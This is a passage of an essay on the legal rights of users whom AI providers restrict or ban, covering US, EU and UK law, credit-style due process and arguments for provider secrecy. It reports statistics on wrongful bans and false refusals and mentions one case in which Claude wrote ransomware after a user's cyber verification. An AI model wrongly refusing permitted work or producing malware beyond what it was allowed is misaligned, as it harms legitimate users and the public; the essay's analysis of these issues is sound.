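Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair and deceptive practices in most industries. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. A few weeks of delayed answers is a minor injury, but the FTC can treat a small harm to many people as substantial. Ruth could hardly avoid crossing a threshold that OpenAI keeps secret, although the company would reply that she can switch to a competitor. Weighing the harm against the benefits would be the hardest part, because the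 restrictions presumably stop some attackers, and without error rates nobody can say how many legitimate users they also affect.

The FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is probably the closest precedent. The agency alleged that Rite Aid's facial recognition system wrongly matched customers to a list of suspected shoplifters, and that employees followed some of them or told them to leave. In a December 2023 settlement, Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology this way. If it later adopts a similar system, it must tell people when it acts against them because of a match and answer their complaints in writing. Ruth would like much the same from OpenAI. But the settlement binds only Rite Aid, and a public accusation of theft is a more obvious injury than a slow chatbot. She also can't sue under Section 5 herself.

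Many states have similar laws that do let individuals sue. In California, Ruth would generally need to have lost money or property, which she might show if she paid for a month of a model she could barely use. It would help more if the company had broken a promise. In January, OpenAI promised that wrongly classified adults would always have a quick way to confirm their age, so an adult who cannot confirm it has a plausible deception claim. Security researchers have no such promise, and OpenAI warns even approved Daybreak members to expect blocks.

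Whether civil rights law protects a refused user depends on the reason for the refusal. The federal law on public accommodations covers places such as hotels, restaurants and theatres, and doesn't obviously cover chatbots. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act is broader because it covers all business establishments. In *White v. Square* (2019), the California Supreme Court allowed a bankruptcy lawyer to sue a payments company whose online terms excluded his profession, even though he had never signed up. The court left open whether the Act prohibits discrimination based on occupation.

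The Act lists traits including race, religion, disability and citizenship, but not a history of risky-looking prompts. A plaintiff usually has to prove intentional discrimination, so showing that a neutral rule affects one group more than others normally isn't enough. Ruth would have a much stronger claim if a provider had refused her because of her nationality instead of her flags.

### Automated decision laws in California and Colorado

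California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on automated decisions, and businesses must comply from January 2027. People get a notice in advance, a right to opt out (with exceptions) and a right to learn how the system was used on them. The rules apply to "significant decisions", meaning decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, healthcare, or work and pay. Access to an AI model isn't on the list. Ruth could say that she lost a contract because she lost Codex, but OpenAI wasn't deciding whether to hire her. An earlier draft also included essential goods and services, but its examples were things like groceries and fuel.

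The law firm ZwillGen points out that the rules also exclude systems whose outputs get meaningful human review. A provider could therefore avoid the rules by having staff properly check each restriction.

An older Californian right is more useful to her. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents ask a business for the personal information it holds about them, and in 2022 the state's attorney general said this includes inferences the business has drawn itself. A flag marking Ruth as a possible attacker looks like such an inference, so she could ask for it, although OpenAI might cite trade secrets or one of the Act's other exceptions. The request wouldn't oblige OpenAI to lift the restriction.

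Colorado's new law, Senate Bill 26-189, gives people almost exactly the rights Ruth wants. According to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, a company that uses an automated tool to make an adverse decision must explain the decision and the tool's role within 30 days. The person can have inaccurate data corrected and, where commercially reasonable, get a human review. The reviewer must have the authority to override the result and not simply defer to the tool.

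But the law covers only decisions in fields such as education, employment, lending, insurance, healthcare and public benefits. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* limits the employment category to work that creates, or may create, an employer-employee relationship, so it wouldn't help Ruth even if a client had used such a tool to reject her as a contractor. The law also excludes certain uses of automated tools for cybersecurity, fraud prevention and identity verification, the purposes providers give for most of their account checks. Companies don't have to correct scores or predictions, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

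The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) still gave that date in July. Elon Musk's AI company xAI had sued over the earlier version and signalled that it would challenge the replacement, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that a federal executive order against state AI laws adds further uncertainty. The law would not cover Ruth in any case.

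### What the GDPR lets a user see

If Ruth lived in Vienna, she could start with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It covers personal data in almost any industry, so her case wouldn't have to fall within a list of fields. Article 15 would entitle her to a copy of the data OpenAI holds about her, and to know why OpenAI uses it, where it came from, who has received it and how long OpenAI expects to keep it. Flags on her account should count as personal data, because EU courts treat opinions about an identifiable person that way. OpenAI would normally have a month to answer, or up to three for a complex request.

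She may have trouble if she reached the model through another firm's security tool. OpenAI might then know her only by a scrambled identifier, and a company that can't tell whose record it holds doesn't have to answer a request until the person supplies enough information to find the record. She would first have to get the identifier from the tool's developer.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" them. A company can still automate such a decision if that is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on contract or consent, it must let the person get a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision. Article 15 also requires the company to give people "meaningful information about the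 logic involved" in decisions that fall under Article 22.

### When a score is a decision: *SCHUFA*

In its December 2023 judgment in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), the EU's Court of Justice considered what counts as a decision. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. When the applicant asked for an explanation, SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method but kept the weightings secret. It argued that the bank had made the decision.

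The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it to begin, carry out or end a contract. On SCHUFA's view, the applicant would have had no way to get an explanation, because the agency wouldn't owe one for a decision it hadn't made, and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

OpenAI both scores Ruth and restricts her, so she doesn't need this ruling to show that OpenAI has made a decision. The ruling matters more when one company scores a user and another restricts them. If a provider nearly always refuses people who fail an identity vendor's risk check, the vendor may be making the decision. The same could be true of OpenAI when it warns a developer about a user's identifier and the developer then cuts the user off.

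Ruth's main difficulty is showing that the restriction affects her significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. A delay of a few seconds almost certainly doesn't, but losing an account she uses for work might. Two Dutch rulings support her. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud, and found that human involvement in the process was little more than symbolic. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court applied it to X, which had automatically limited the visibility of an account that Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, used professionally. Courts elsewhere in the EU don't have to follow these rulings, which would also be weaker support for someone who had lost only an evening of role play.

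OpenAI could also argue that its staff made the decision. That argument would work for a ban that a trained reviewer had properly considered, but it would be hard to make for a check that runs automatically on every request.

### What explanation the provider owes: *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. Many AI subscriptions cost more than that, so a low monthly price alone shouldn't keep Ruth's case outside Article 22.

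The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complex formula isn't enough, because most people couldn't use it. The Court suggested that a company might instead tell the person how much different data would have changed the outcome. OpenAI might adequately explain its decision to Ruth by telling her that it restricted her because she sent 14 requests for exploit code in five days, and that it wouldn't have done so if she had sent half as many.

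OpenAI would object that attackers could use the same information to stay under the threshold. The Court dealt with a similar objection about trade secrets. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. A national law can't exclude every trade secret from disclosure. A security threshold isn't quite the same as a trade secret, but a court is unlikely to let the provider alone decide what to withhold.

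### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon amend these articles. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. It would have rewritten Article 22 as a list of cases in which companies may automate decisions, and let them treat automation as necessary for a contract even where a human could make the decision. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services (EDRi, 2026).

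The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, have been more cautious. Barczentewicz (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that their May text restored the "right not to be subject" wording and moved the point about contracts into a recital, an explanatory passage that guides interpretation but isn't binding in the way the law's articles are. The Council's June draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), did the same. Even in a recital, the point about contracts would make it easier for OpenAI to argue that it needs automated checks to provide the service, but Ruth would keep her right to contest the result.

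Her right to see the data matters more, and the two versions treat it differently. The Commission wanted to let companies refuse people who abuse access requests for purposes other than protecting their data. Ruth mainly wants her account back, so a provider might have used this rule to refuse her request. Under the June draft, the company would have to show an abusive intention, such as provoking a refusal in order to claim compensation.

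The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on 21 October. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the European Parliament should settle its own position in February, and the two institutions then have to negotiate. Until they finish, Articles 15 and 22 apply in their current form.

### Which chatbot features fall under the DSA

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online intermediaries in the EU. Its Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information that users provide. If a hosting service suspends a user's account or restricts their service because their content was illegal or broke its terms, it must give them a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts, the rule the user broke, any use of automation and the ways to appeal. Ruth would learn far more from such a statement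 than from an email naming a category of abuse.

Articles 20 and 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act apply only to online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread users' content to the public. A platform must accept complaints for at least six months after a decision, and it can't use software alone to resolve them. The user can also take the dispute to a certified independent body, whose decision isn't binding. Small companies are mostly exempt.

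A private conversation with a chatbot doesn't fit neatly into the legal categories of hosting and platform. Saved chats and uploaded files look like hosting, although a provider might say that it stores them only to generate answers. A public gallery of user-made apps looks like a platform. If OpenAI answers an API request and keeps nothing, it is probably acting as neither a host nor a platform.

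Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) acknowledges that the Digital Services Act (DSA) covers "some aspects" of Claude.ai. The overview doesn't list them, but it mentions blocking web addresses in search results and taking action against accounts. According to Anthropic's transparency hub, its DSA reports include complaint handling for the features in scope. So at least one provider already runs a DSA complaints process, though users may struggle to tell which restrictions it covers.

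If OpenAI closed Ruth's whole account, she would lose her stored files and anything she had published, and Article 17 would have a good chance of applying. She could rely on Articles 20 and 21 most easily if the decision also removed something public. If OpenAI only slowed her requests for exploit code, she would have to argue that this was a partial suspension of a hosting service, and that argument seems weak.

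### The AI Act

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned some forms of social scoring, by companies as well as governments. The ban covers AI systems that score people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to people being treated badly in an unrelated context, or in a way that is unjustified or disproportionate to their behaviour.

When OpenAI restricts Ruth's security work because of her earlier security work, the context is the same. She might argue that a permanent ban from every model is disproportionate to a few authorised scans, but a regulator would first have to accept that a count of risky prompts is a social score. Most cybersecurity flags are very different from the practices that the ban on social scoring targets. That ban would be much more relevant if a provider refused someone coding help because they had talked to the chatbot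 about their debts.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk AI systems. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only to uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The list includes credit scoring, as *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Services* (2025) notes, but not access to a general AI model. The European rules therefore treat Ruth's loan application as higher risk than her Codex account. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave final approval in June to amendments that delay the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027.

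### The United Kingdom's 2025 changes

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. Companies can now automate significant decisions on most of the legal grounds for using personal data, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. But they must tell the person about the decision and let them respond, get human intervention and contest it. A decision counts as automated if no human was meaningfully involved.

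The UK version might be slightly better for Ruth than the EU one. She was never likely to stop OpenAI from using automated checks, and the UK text is more direct about the duty to inform her. She would still have to show that the restriction affected her significantly. The Act also requires companies to provide a way to complain about how they handle personal data and to acknowledge complaints within 30 days. However, a company answering an access request only has to make a reasonable and proportionate search.

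In the table, a "restriction" means a few weeks of delays and refusals on Ruth's security requests, and a "ban" means she loses her whole account. Each row assumes she lives where the law applies.

| Law | Trigger | Right | Likely coverage for Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCRA (US) | Adverse action based on a reporting agency's report | Notice, copy of the file, dispute | No for a provider's own score; probably yes for a pooled database; uncertain for a vendor's score |
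| FTC Act and state equivalents | Unfair or deceptive practice | Agency action; private suits in many states | Possible but weak, unless the provider broke a promise |
| Unruh Act (California) | Intentional discrimination on a protected trait | Private suit for damages | No, if the flags are the real reason |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Business holds personal information | Access, including to inferences | Probably yes, subject to exceptions |
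| California automated decision rules (from January 2027) | Automated decision on finance, housing, education, work or healthcare | Notice, opt-out, information on the logic | No |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | Adverse decision in a listed field | Explanation, correction, human review | No |
| GDPR Article 15 | Company holds personal data | Copy of the data and details of its use | Yes, though the provider may withhold parts |
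| GDPR Article 22 | Solely automated decision with significant effects | Human intervention and contest; explanation through Article 15 | Probably yes for an automated ban; uncertain for a restriction |
| DSA Article 17 | Hosting service restricts a user over content | Statement of reasons | Fairly likely for a ban; doubtful for a restriction |
| DSA Articles 20 and 21 | Online platform restricts a user over content | Internal complaint, outside dispute body | Only where public features are involved |
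| AI Act Article 5 | Social score used out of context or disproportionately | Ban on the practice | Unlikely |
| AI Act Article 86 | Decision based on a listed high-risk system | Explanation from the deployer | No |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information, human intervention, contest | Probably yes for an automated ban; uncertain for a restriction |

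## The case for credit-style rights

Ruth's legal rights currently depend on where she lives, whether companies have pooled their data, and whether a restriction touches her stored files. Some legal scholars think the scoring itself should be enough to give her rights. They argue that anyone who scores people and acts on the score owes them notice, reasons, access to the record, correction of mistakes, and review by someone who can reverse the decision. OpenAI would have to tell Ruth that it had restricted her account, show her the flagged requests and explain why they counted against her. It would also have to consider her client's written permission and give the case to a person who could lift the restriction.

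The model for this view is due process, the American constitutional rule that the government can't take away someone's liberty or property without a fair procedure, which means at least notice and a hearing before an impartial adjudicator. The rule binds only the government. In *The Scored Society*, the law professors Citron and Pasquale (2014) concede that it doesn't currently cover FICO or the credit bureaus, and it presumably doesn't cover OpenAI either. The professors are therefore proposing something new, and they need to explain why private companies should accept it. Supporters of this view argue from accuracy, dignity and power, and a provider could satisfy any one of these arguments while failing the other two.

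### Accuracy

People who contest decisions expose errors that the scorer might never find alone. Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) made this argument about US government agencies, some of which had let software cut off people's Medicaid and food stamps. Programmers in Colorado sometimes changed the state's benefit rules when translating them into code. The software asked food stamp applicants whether they were beggars, and it apparently held breast cancer patients to income and asset limits that the law didn't allow. A patient who successfully challenged those limits would have helped everyone else in her position.

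Courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure a person is due. They weigh the person's interest, the risk of error and the likely value of an extra safeguard against what the safeguard would cost the government. Citron thinks this test works badly for software because it weighs the high cost of examining a program against only one person's loss.

Suppose it costs $50,000 to examine how OpenAI flags cybersecurity requests, the examination has a 50% chance of finding and fixing a fault, and each wrongly restricted user loses $400. A court that considers only Ruth compares the $50,000 with an expected benefit of $200. If 2,000 users suffer from the same fault, the court should compare the $50,000 with their combined expected benefit of $400,000. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* similarly argues that, when governments use AI, a challenge to one decision can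 uncover systemic errors and save money in the long run.

The reviewer has to be able to see what happened and be willing to disagree with the computer. Citron wants audit trails that record the facts and rules behind each step of a decision. She would also train hearing officers to recognise automation bias, the tendency to presume that a computer is right, and make them explain in detail why they relied on an automated finding. Under these rules, an OpenAI reviewer couldn't reject Ruth's appeal just because her account had several flags. The reviewer would have to identify the requests that mattered and explain why her client's permission didn't change the result.

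Appeals mostly reveal false refusals, though, because Ruth has reason to complain about one, while an attacker whom OpenAI has missed will keep quiet. A provider that learned only from appeals would tend to loosen its thresholds, whether or not that was wise. It would also have to fix the faulty rule, since restoring Ruth's account alone would not help the other 1,999 users. Citron partly deals with this by requiring agencies to test their software on hypothetical cases before launch and whenever policies change.

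### Dignity

Under the dignity argument, OpenAI would owe Ruth an answer even if appeals never uncovered an error, because she can understand an accusation and respond to it. Crawford and Schultz (2014), in *Big Data and Due Process*, draw on a list of due process values that includes participation and dignity as well as accuracy, and point out that some of these values matter to people even when they lose. Citron and Pasquale accept that companies can have legitimate reasons for secrecy. They think the threat to dignity from secret, automated scoring more than outweighs those reasons, though they assert this more than they argue for it.

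Crawford and Schultz argue that the worse the loss, the more procedure a person should get, a sliding scale they take from an article by the judge Henry Friendly. This is their answer to the objection that private businesses turn people away without explanation all the time, and few of us think a restaurant owes a hearing to someone who can't get a table. Friendly considered expulsion from school more serious than suspension, and dismissal more serious when it carries a moral stigma. He also thought it worse to act against someone than to deny a request, and ranked the loss of a professional licence near the top.

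On this scale, OpenAI would owe Ruth little for a delay of a few seconds, perhaps just an accurate notice. If it banned her for "Cyber Abuse", it would take away a tool she works with and accuse her of something close to a crime, so she would have a good claim to see the evidence and reply to it. It would also owe more to a Daybreak member whose access it revoked than to a first-time applicant.

Dignity is the hardest of these demands to meet by improving the system. A provider could cut its error rate by testing its classifiers on made-up accounts, without contacting users, but Ruth still wouldn't know what she had supposedly done.

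### Power

Citron and Pasquale describe the new algorithmic decision-makers as "sovereign over important aspects of individual lives", and warn of a feudal order run by companies that answer to nobody. In practical terms, a company can use a secret score in ways it wouldn't defend in public, such as to punish a critic, who would struggle to prove it.

Crawford and Schultz compare this with the separation of powers. In government, one body writes the rules, another enforces them and a third judges individual cases. They liken the designer of a scoring algorithm to the lawmaker, the person who runs it to the executive and its output to the judge, with little or no regulation of how these interact. OpenAI alone writes the policy, sets the threshold, flags Ruth and hears her appeal. It also has a stake in the result, because it loses a subscription if it wrongly keeps her out but could face a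 scandal if it wrongly lets an attacker back in.

They propose a neutral data arbiter, an outside body that could examine the data and logic behind a decision when security or trade secrets prevent the user from seeing them. They suggest the FTC could do this by investigating complaints. For decisions that people can't detect, they think oversight and auditing by public agencies might work better than individual hearings. The flag that makes GPT-6 Astra refuse more dual-use requests would probably fall into this category, since Ruth can't appeal against a flag she doesn't know about.

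Other writers have extended the idea beyond individual users. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* considers how the public might contest AI companies' decisions about developing and using AI, since these companies invoke democratic values to gain legitimacy. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for recognising group rights to contest AI systems. With such rights, independent security researchers could challenge a threshold together, which seems more realistic than expecting Ruth to do it alone between jobs.

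### How to write a right to contest

Recent US proposals have mostly tried to regulate AI systems as a whole, before they cause harm. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that people also need an individual right to challenge decisions. They classify such rights on two scales, one from detailed rules to general standards, and the other from mainly guaranteeing a procedure to also settling who should win.

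The laws Ruth has already encountered show how much this matters. The dispute process for credit reports is close to a detailed rule, with a 30-day deadline, and is partly substantive, because the bureau must delete an entry that nobody can verify. The GDPR's right to contest an automated decision is much closer to a procedural standard. It entitles Ruth to human involvement and a chance to argue her case, but doesn't specify when that person should agree with her. A provider could try to meet such a right with an appeal form and a stock reply.

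Some proposals for credit scoring would also work badly for AI trust scores. Citron and Pasquale suggest software that shows a borrower how her score would change if she left a bill unpaid for 60 days. They doubt that many people would use it to game their credit scores, because the signals are hard to fake, but acknowledge that gaming is a real concern online. An attacker could use similar software for trust scores to find out how many exploits OpenAI will tolerate in a week.

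### Campaigns over AI accounts

No AI Lockout, a student-led campaign, applies these ideas to AI accounts. It calls for clear reasons for bans, real human review, warnings where appropriate, a way to export data after a lockout, and a path back to the service. The demand for data export has no close equivalent in lending, because refused borrowers don't usually lose their files. Someone locked out of Claude after a year of work may lose the record of several projects.

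The campaign began with the case of its founder's father, who paid for Anthropic's Claude Max plan. The family says Anthropic banned him, citing suspicious signals and its usage policy, but didn't tell him what he had done. He appealed, sent several follow-up emails over three or four weeks and never heard from a human. Its final reply cited "a violation of our Usage Policy" without specifying which part. Like the complaints about OpenAI, this account is better evidence of how little the company explains than of a wrongful ban.

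The campaign also cites figures published by Anthropic. From July to December 2025, the company banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, so about 3.3% of appeals succeeded. The rate could be low because nearly all the bans were correct or because reviewers seldom change their minds, and the figures don't show which. Many of the banned accounts may also have belonged to spammers who never meant to appeal. Still, the 1,700 users whose bans were overturned would presumably have stayed banned without an appeal process.

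Fears that AI companies will refuse users because of their views rest on weaker evidence. In *Claude shows the future*, an opinion column for the conservative outlet Blaze Media, Kendal (2026) argues that AI companies could tilt markets and politics by denying their tools to lawful groups with unpopular views. He says he has seen a real example of such censorship. That should count as an allegation, since refusing someone over their opinions and enforcing a usage policy can look identical from outside. The discretion that makes people suspicious is documented. Anthropic, for example, reserves the right to withdraw security access "in our sole discretion". A specific, recorded reason for each refusal would give a wronged group something to disprove and an innocent company a way to answer the charge.

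Consumer groups have made related demands about finance. Consumer Reports' *Consumer Welfare in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) draws on a survey of 4,073 American adults about AI in financial services. Half said that a simple way to dispute or appeal AI decisions would increase their trust. If an AI error affected them, 48% would want a human to review the decision and 47% would want a clear explanation. Appeals were no more popular than independent audits (51%) or being able to opt out of AI decisions (53%). Because the survey was about finance rather than chatbot bans, it supports the campaigners only indirectly.

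### The objection about pooled data

Someone could accept every right in credit law and still deny that those rights should apply to AI. A false entry at a credit bureau can follow a person to almost every lender, whereas OpenAI mostly uses what Ruth did on its own service. She chose to be its customer, she knows what she typed, and she can take her work to a competitor that has never seen the flag. On this view, OpenAI is more like a shopkeeper who remembers a difficult customer than a credit bureau, and Congress left a business's records of its own dealings with customers out of the FCRA.

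Credit law doesn't consistently treat a lender's own records differently from shared ones. Regulation B requires a lender to give reasons even when it relies only on its own dealings with the applicant. The credit analogy therefore supports notice and reasons for a provider's private score, though it gives less support to the other credit-style rights.

Citron and Pasquale would go further. They split scoring into gathering data, calculating the score, passing it on and using it, and they attach different rights to each step. Pooling mostly concerns passing scores on. At the gathering step, if a firm holds data on more than 2,000 people, they would let those people inspect and correct it, whatever the firm does with it afterwards. They also cite CompuCredit, a lender that allegedly marked down its own cardholders for paying for things like marriage counselling and tyre repairs. Ruth's case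 is only partly comparable, because her flags came from the same kind of work that OpenAI then restricted, whereas counselling has no obvious connection to debt.

Ruth also may not know what is on her record, even if she knows what she typed. Crawford and Schultz discuss the retailer Target, which used customers' purchases to predict which of them were pregnant. The customers probably knew that Target recorded what they bought, but few would have expected it to draw that conclusion. OpenAI could similarly infer malice from a week of prompts that Ruth remembers and considers harmless.

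The objection is partly right, because a flag that stays with one provider usually does less damage. On Friendly's scale, less damage justifies giving Ruth less procedure, though not much less if only two or three companies sell a model good enough for her work. But keeping the flag with one provider also makes independent review more important, since OpenAI would otherwise be the only one checking its own flag.

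## The case for provider discretion

Any right Ruth gets to see and dispute the evidence for her restriction would also go to the attackers OpenAI is trying to keep out. Providers therefore want discretion, meaning the freedom to refuse users on their own judgement and to keep some of their reasons secret. An argument for discretion can justify hiding where a threshold lies without justifying hiding that someone has crossed it, so each argument should be checked for how much secrecy it justifies.

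### The harm a missed attacker can do

A lender that approves a bad borrower loses at most about what it lent. If it loses $20,000 on a car loan that goes unpaid and earns $2,000 on one that is repaid, it should refuse anyone with more than about a 9% chance of defaulting. In general, the break-even probability is C / (C + H), where C is the cost of wrongly refusing someone and H is the harm from wrongly accepting them. If a missed attacker does $4 million of damage and a wrongly restricted user loses $400, an AI provider should restrict anyone with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being an attacker.

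As models become more capable, their misuse can do more harm. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had already decided to tolerate false alarms. According to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), its monitor caught 77.8% of the risky prompts in a deliberately difficult test, but only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged were risky. OpenAI said it was putting safety first by trying to catch as many dangerous interactions as possible.

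However, this arithmetic would apparently justify restricting every account. In the earlier example, attackers held 100 of the 100,000 accounts, so an account picked at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of belonging to an attacker, which is ten times the break-even probability. The calculation should count only the damage that a restriction prevents, and an attacker who loses Codex may use another model. If only one restricted attacker in 100 gave up, and the rest did as much damage as before, the break-even probability would rise to about 1%.

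Even with numbers that favour the provider, this argument is about where to set the threshold. Catching 90 of those 100 attackers meant restricting 999 legitimate users, about 92% of everyone restricted. A provider that knowingly accepts this many false refusals has a stronger reason to offer those users a way to regain access.

### Using the account to read intent

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a prompt asking for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular set of tools for building websites. By default, GPT-5.5 refuses or offers safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. For a verified defender, it writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

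A provider that looks only at the request has to give Ruth and an attacker the same answer, and it will refuse both more often as models get more dangerous. If it can also consider who is asking, it can help Ruth while refusing the attacker.

The providers' best argument is probably the one OpenAI made in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). The company said it wanted to make its tools as widely available as possible, using "clear, objective criteria" such as identity verification. It didn't think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

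Outsiders can't tell whether this widens access overall, because they can't observe how strict the model would otherwise have been with everyone. Account records can also narrow access. OpenAI gave logged-in users of GPT-5.3-Codex its advanced cybersecurity capabilities by default, then required those who often used the riskier ones to verify their identity or lose access to them. The flag that makes GPT-6 Astra more cautious only reduces access.

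The argument also gives little support to secrecy. If OpenAI's criteria are clear and objective, it should be able to publish most of them, yet Daybreak still weighs unexplained "risk considerations". And Ruth can only prove who she is if she knows that proof would help. Both companies seem to accept this when they refuse individual requests. OpenAI's default refusal in the React example points to the trusted access programme. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude Code about git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a programmer does things like save changes to a project. Anthropic blocked the request but included a link to its verification form, and approved him a few days later. (Claude then wrote ransomware for him, which the approval was not supposed to allow, so verification may be weaker evidence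 of safety than providers hope.)

### Suspicious activity reports

Secrecy is better justified when attackers are trying to learn the rules in order to stay within them. OpenAI left details out of its public summary of the GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards because attackers might have used those details. It can reasonably hide the threshold, the signals and the weak spots of its classifiers.

Hiding a ban would achieve little, since the attacker will notice that he can't log in. But if OpenAI told him about a flag that gave him more cautious answers than other people get, he might open a new account. The company lists banned users who return under new identities among its remaining risks.

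Banks have faced this problem for decades, and their rules on financial crime are a closer precedent than lending, where the worry is that a customer won't repay. Know-your-customer rules require banks to check who their customers are, learn what their normal activity looks like and watch the riskier ones more closely, because some may be laundering money or defrauding other people. Helton thinks Anthropic's verification programme follows much the same pattern.

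Suppose Ruth's bank notices that she has received $30,000 from an unfamiliar foreign company. Under the federal rule *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* (eCFR), which applies to transactions of at least $5,000, the bank must report the payment if it suspects the money came from crime, or if the payment is unusual for Ruth and the bank can find no reasonable explanation. It normally has 30 days to send a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. Under 31 U.S.C. 5318(g)(2), it may not tell Ruth about the report. The law also protects the bank from liability for reporting the payment and for not telling her.

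FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with four banking regulators, explains that these reports are confidential because disclosure could alert suspects, discourage banks from reporting and endanger the people who file them.

The agencies interpret this secrecy narrowly, so it is weak support for a silent flag at an AI provider. It covers the report and anything that would reveal the report's existence, but not the underlying facts. Ruth's bank may tell her that it is closing her account over suspicious activity, and discuss the date, amount and sender of the payment, even if she could infer that a report probably exists. By analogy, OpenAI could tell Ruth that it restricted her because of the exploits she requested on Tuesday, without telling her how many more she could have requested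 or whether it had contacted the police.

The report doesn't restrict the customer, either. *Talk to Your Customers* (2026), a post on the legal blog Subject to Inquiry, points out that a bank can file one and leave the account alone. The secrecy mainly protects an investigation, whereas keeping quiet about a flag on GPT-6 Astra hides from the customer how the company is treating them. A provider could fairly delay notice while it or the police investigated a specific suspected attack. Indefinite silence towards someone who had merely collected a lot of flags would be much harder to justify.

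### Unexplained account closures

Banks' experience also gives some idea of the drawbacks of secrecy. US financial institutions filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2024, or about 12,870 a day, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). It is unclear how well this system works. GAO (2024), the audit office of Congress, found that the government lacks comprehensive data on financial crime across its law enforcement agencies, which makes it hard to tell whether efforts to combat it are effective.

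Banks close some customers' accounts after filing too many reports about them. Johnson (2024), writing for the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, says the closure is often the customer's first sign of having been flagged. *Understanding Debanking*, a 2026 study from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, blames banks' incentives. A bank can be fined hundreds of millions of dollars for keeping a customer who turns out to be a criminal, but it loses very little by closing an honest customer's account. A common reason for a report is a transaction close to $10,000, because banks must report larger cash transactions and the customer may be trying to avoid that. A shopkeeper depositing $9,500 in takings looks much the same. AI providers have similar incentives, and Ruth is in roughly the shopkeeper's position.

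The CFPB received 8,056 complaints over three years about institutions improperly closing deposit accounts, and 3,899 from people who couldn't open one, according to a Senate Banking Committee memo. American Banker's *How big of a problem is debanking?* reports that many customers said they received no notice of a closure and often waited 30 to 60 days for their money. The complaint counts don't show how many closures were mistakes, and most people with a grievance probably never complain to a federal agency.

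Banks seem to have told customers less than the law allowed. The regulations already exempted underlying facts from the secrecy rule, but banks asked regulators in 2025 to clarify what they could say, and Subject to Inquiry describes their usual messages to customers as "minimalist". Sidley's *Permission to Speak (and a Reason To)* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the joint statement doesn't oblige a bank to explain a closure, but that a bank can no longer blame the secrecy rule for its silence. Staff who are unsure what a secrecy rule covers will tend to say nothing, so an AI provider that wanted to hide only its thresholds would need to write down what its support staff can tell people.

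### The cost of answering appeals

Anthropic received 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take 13,000 hours, or about 14 full-time reviewers for those six months, which a company of Anthropic's size can afford. But if all 1.45 million banned accounts had appealed, it would have needed about 380 reviewers, and properly reviewing weeks of Ruth's security work would take far longer than 15 minutes.

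Easy appeals also attract people who abuse them. The CFPB (2026) reported receiving more than 6.6 million complaints in 2025 and said that credit repair companies and others were misusing the process. The problem would be worse in one respect for an AI provider, because a banned spammer with a thousand accounts could use a model to write a thousand plausible appeals. Reading them would take up time that reviewers could spend looking for attackers. OpenAI already worries that reviewing false alarms delays the detection of malicious users.

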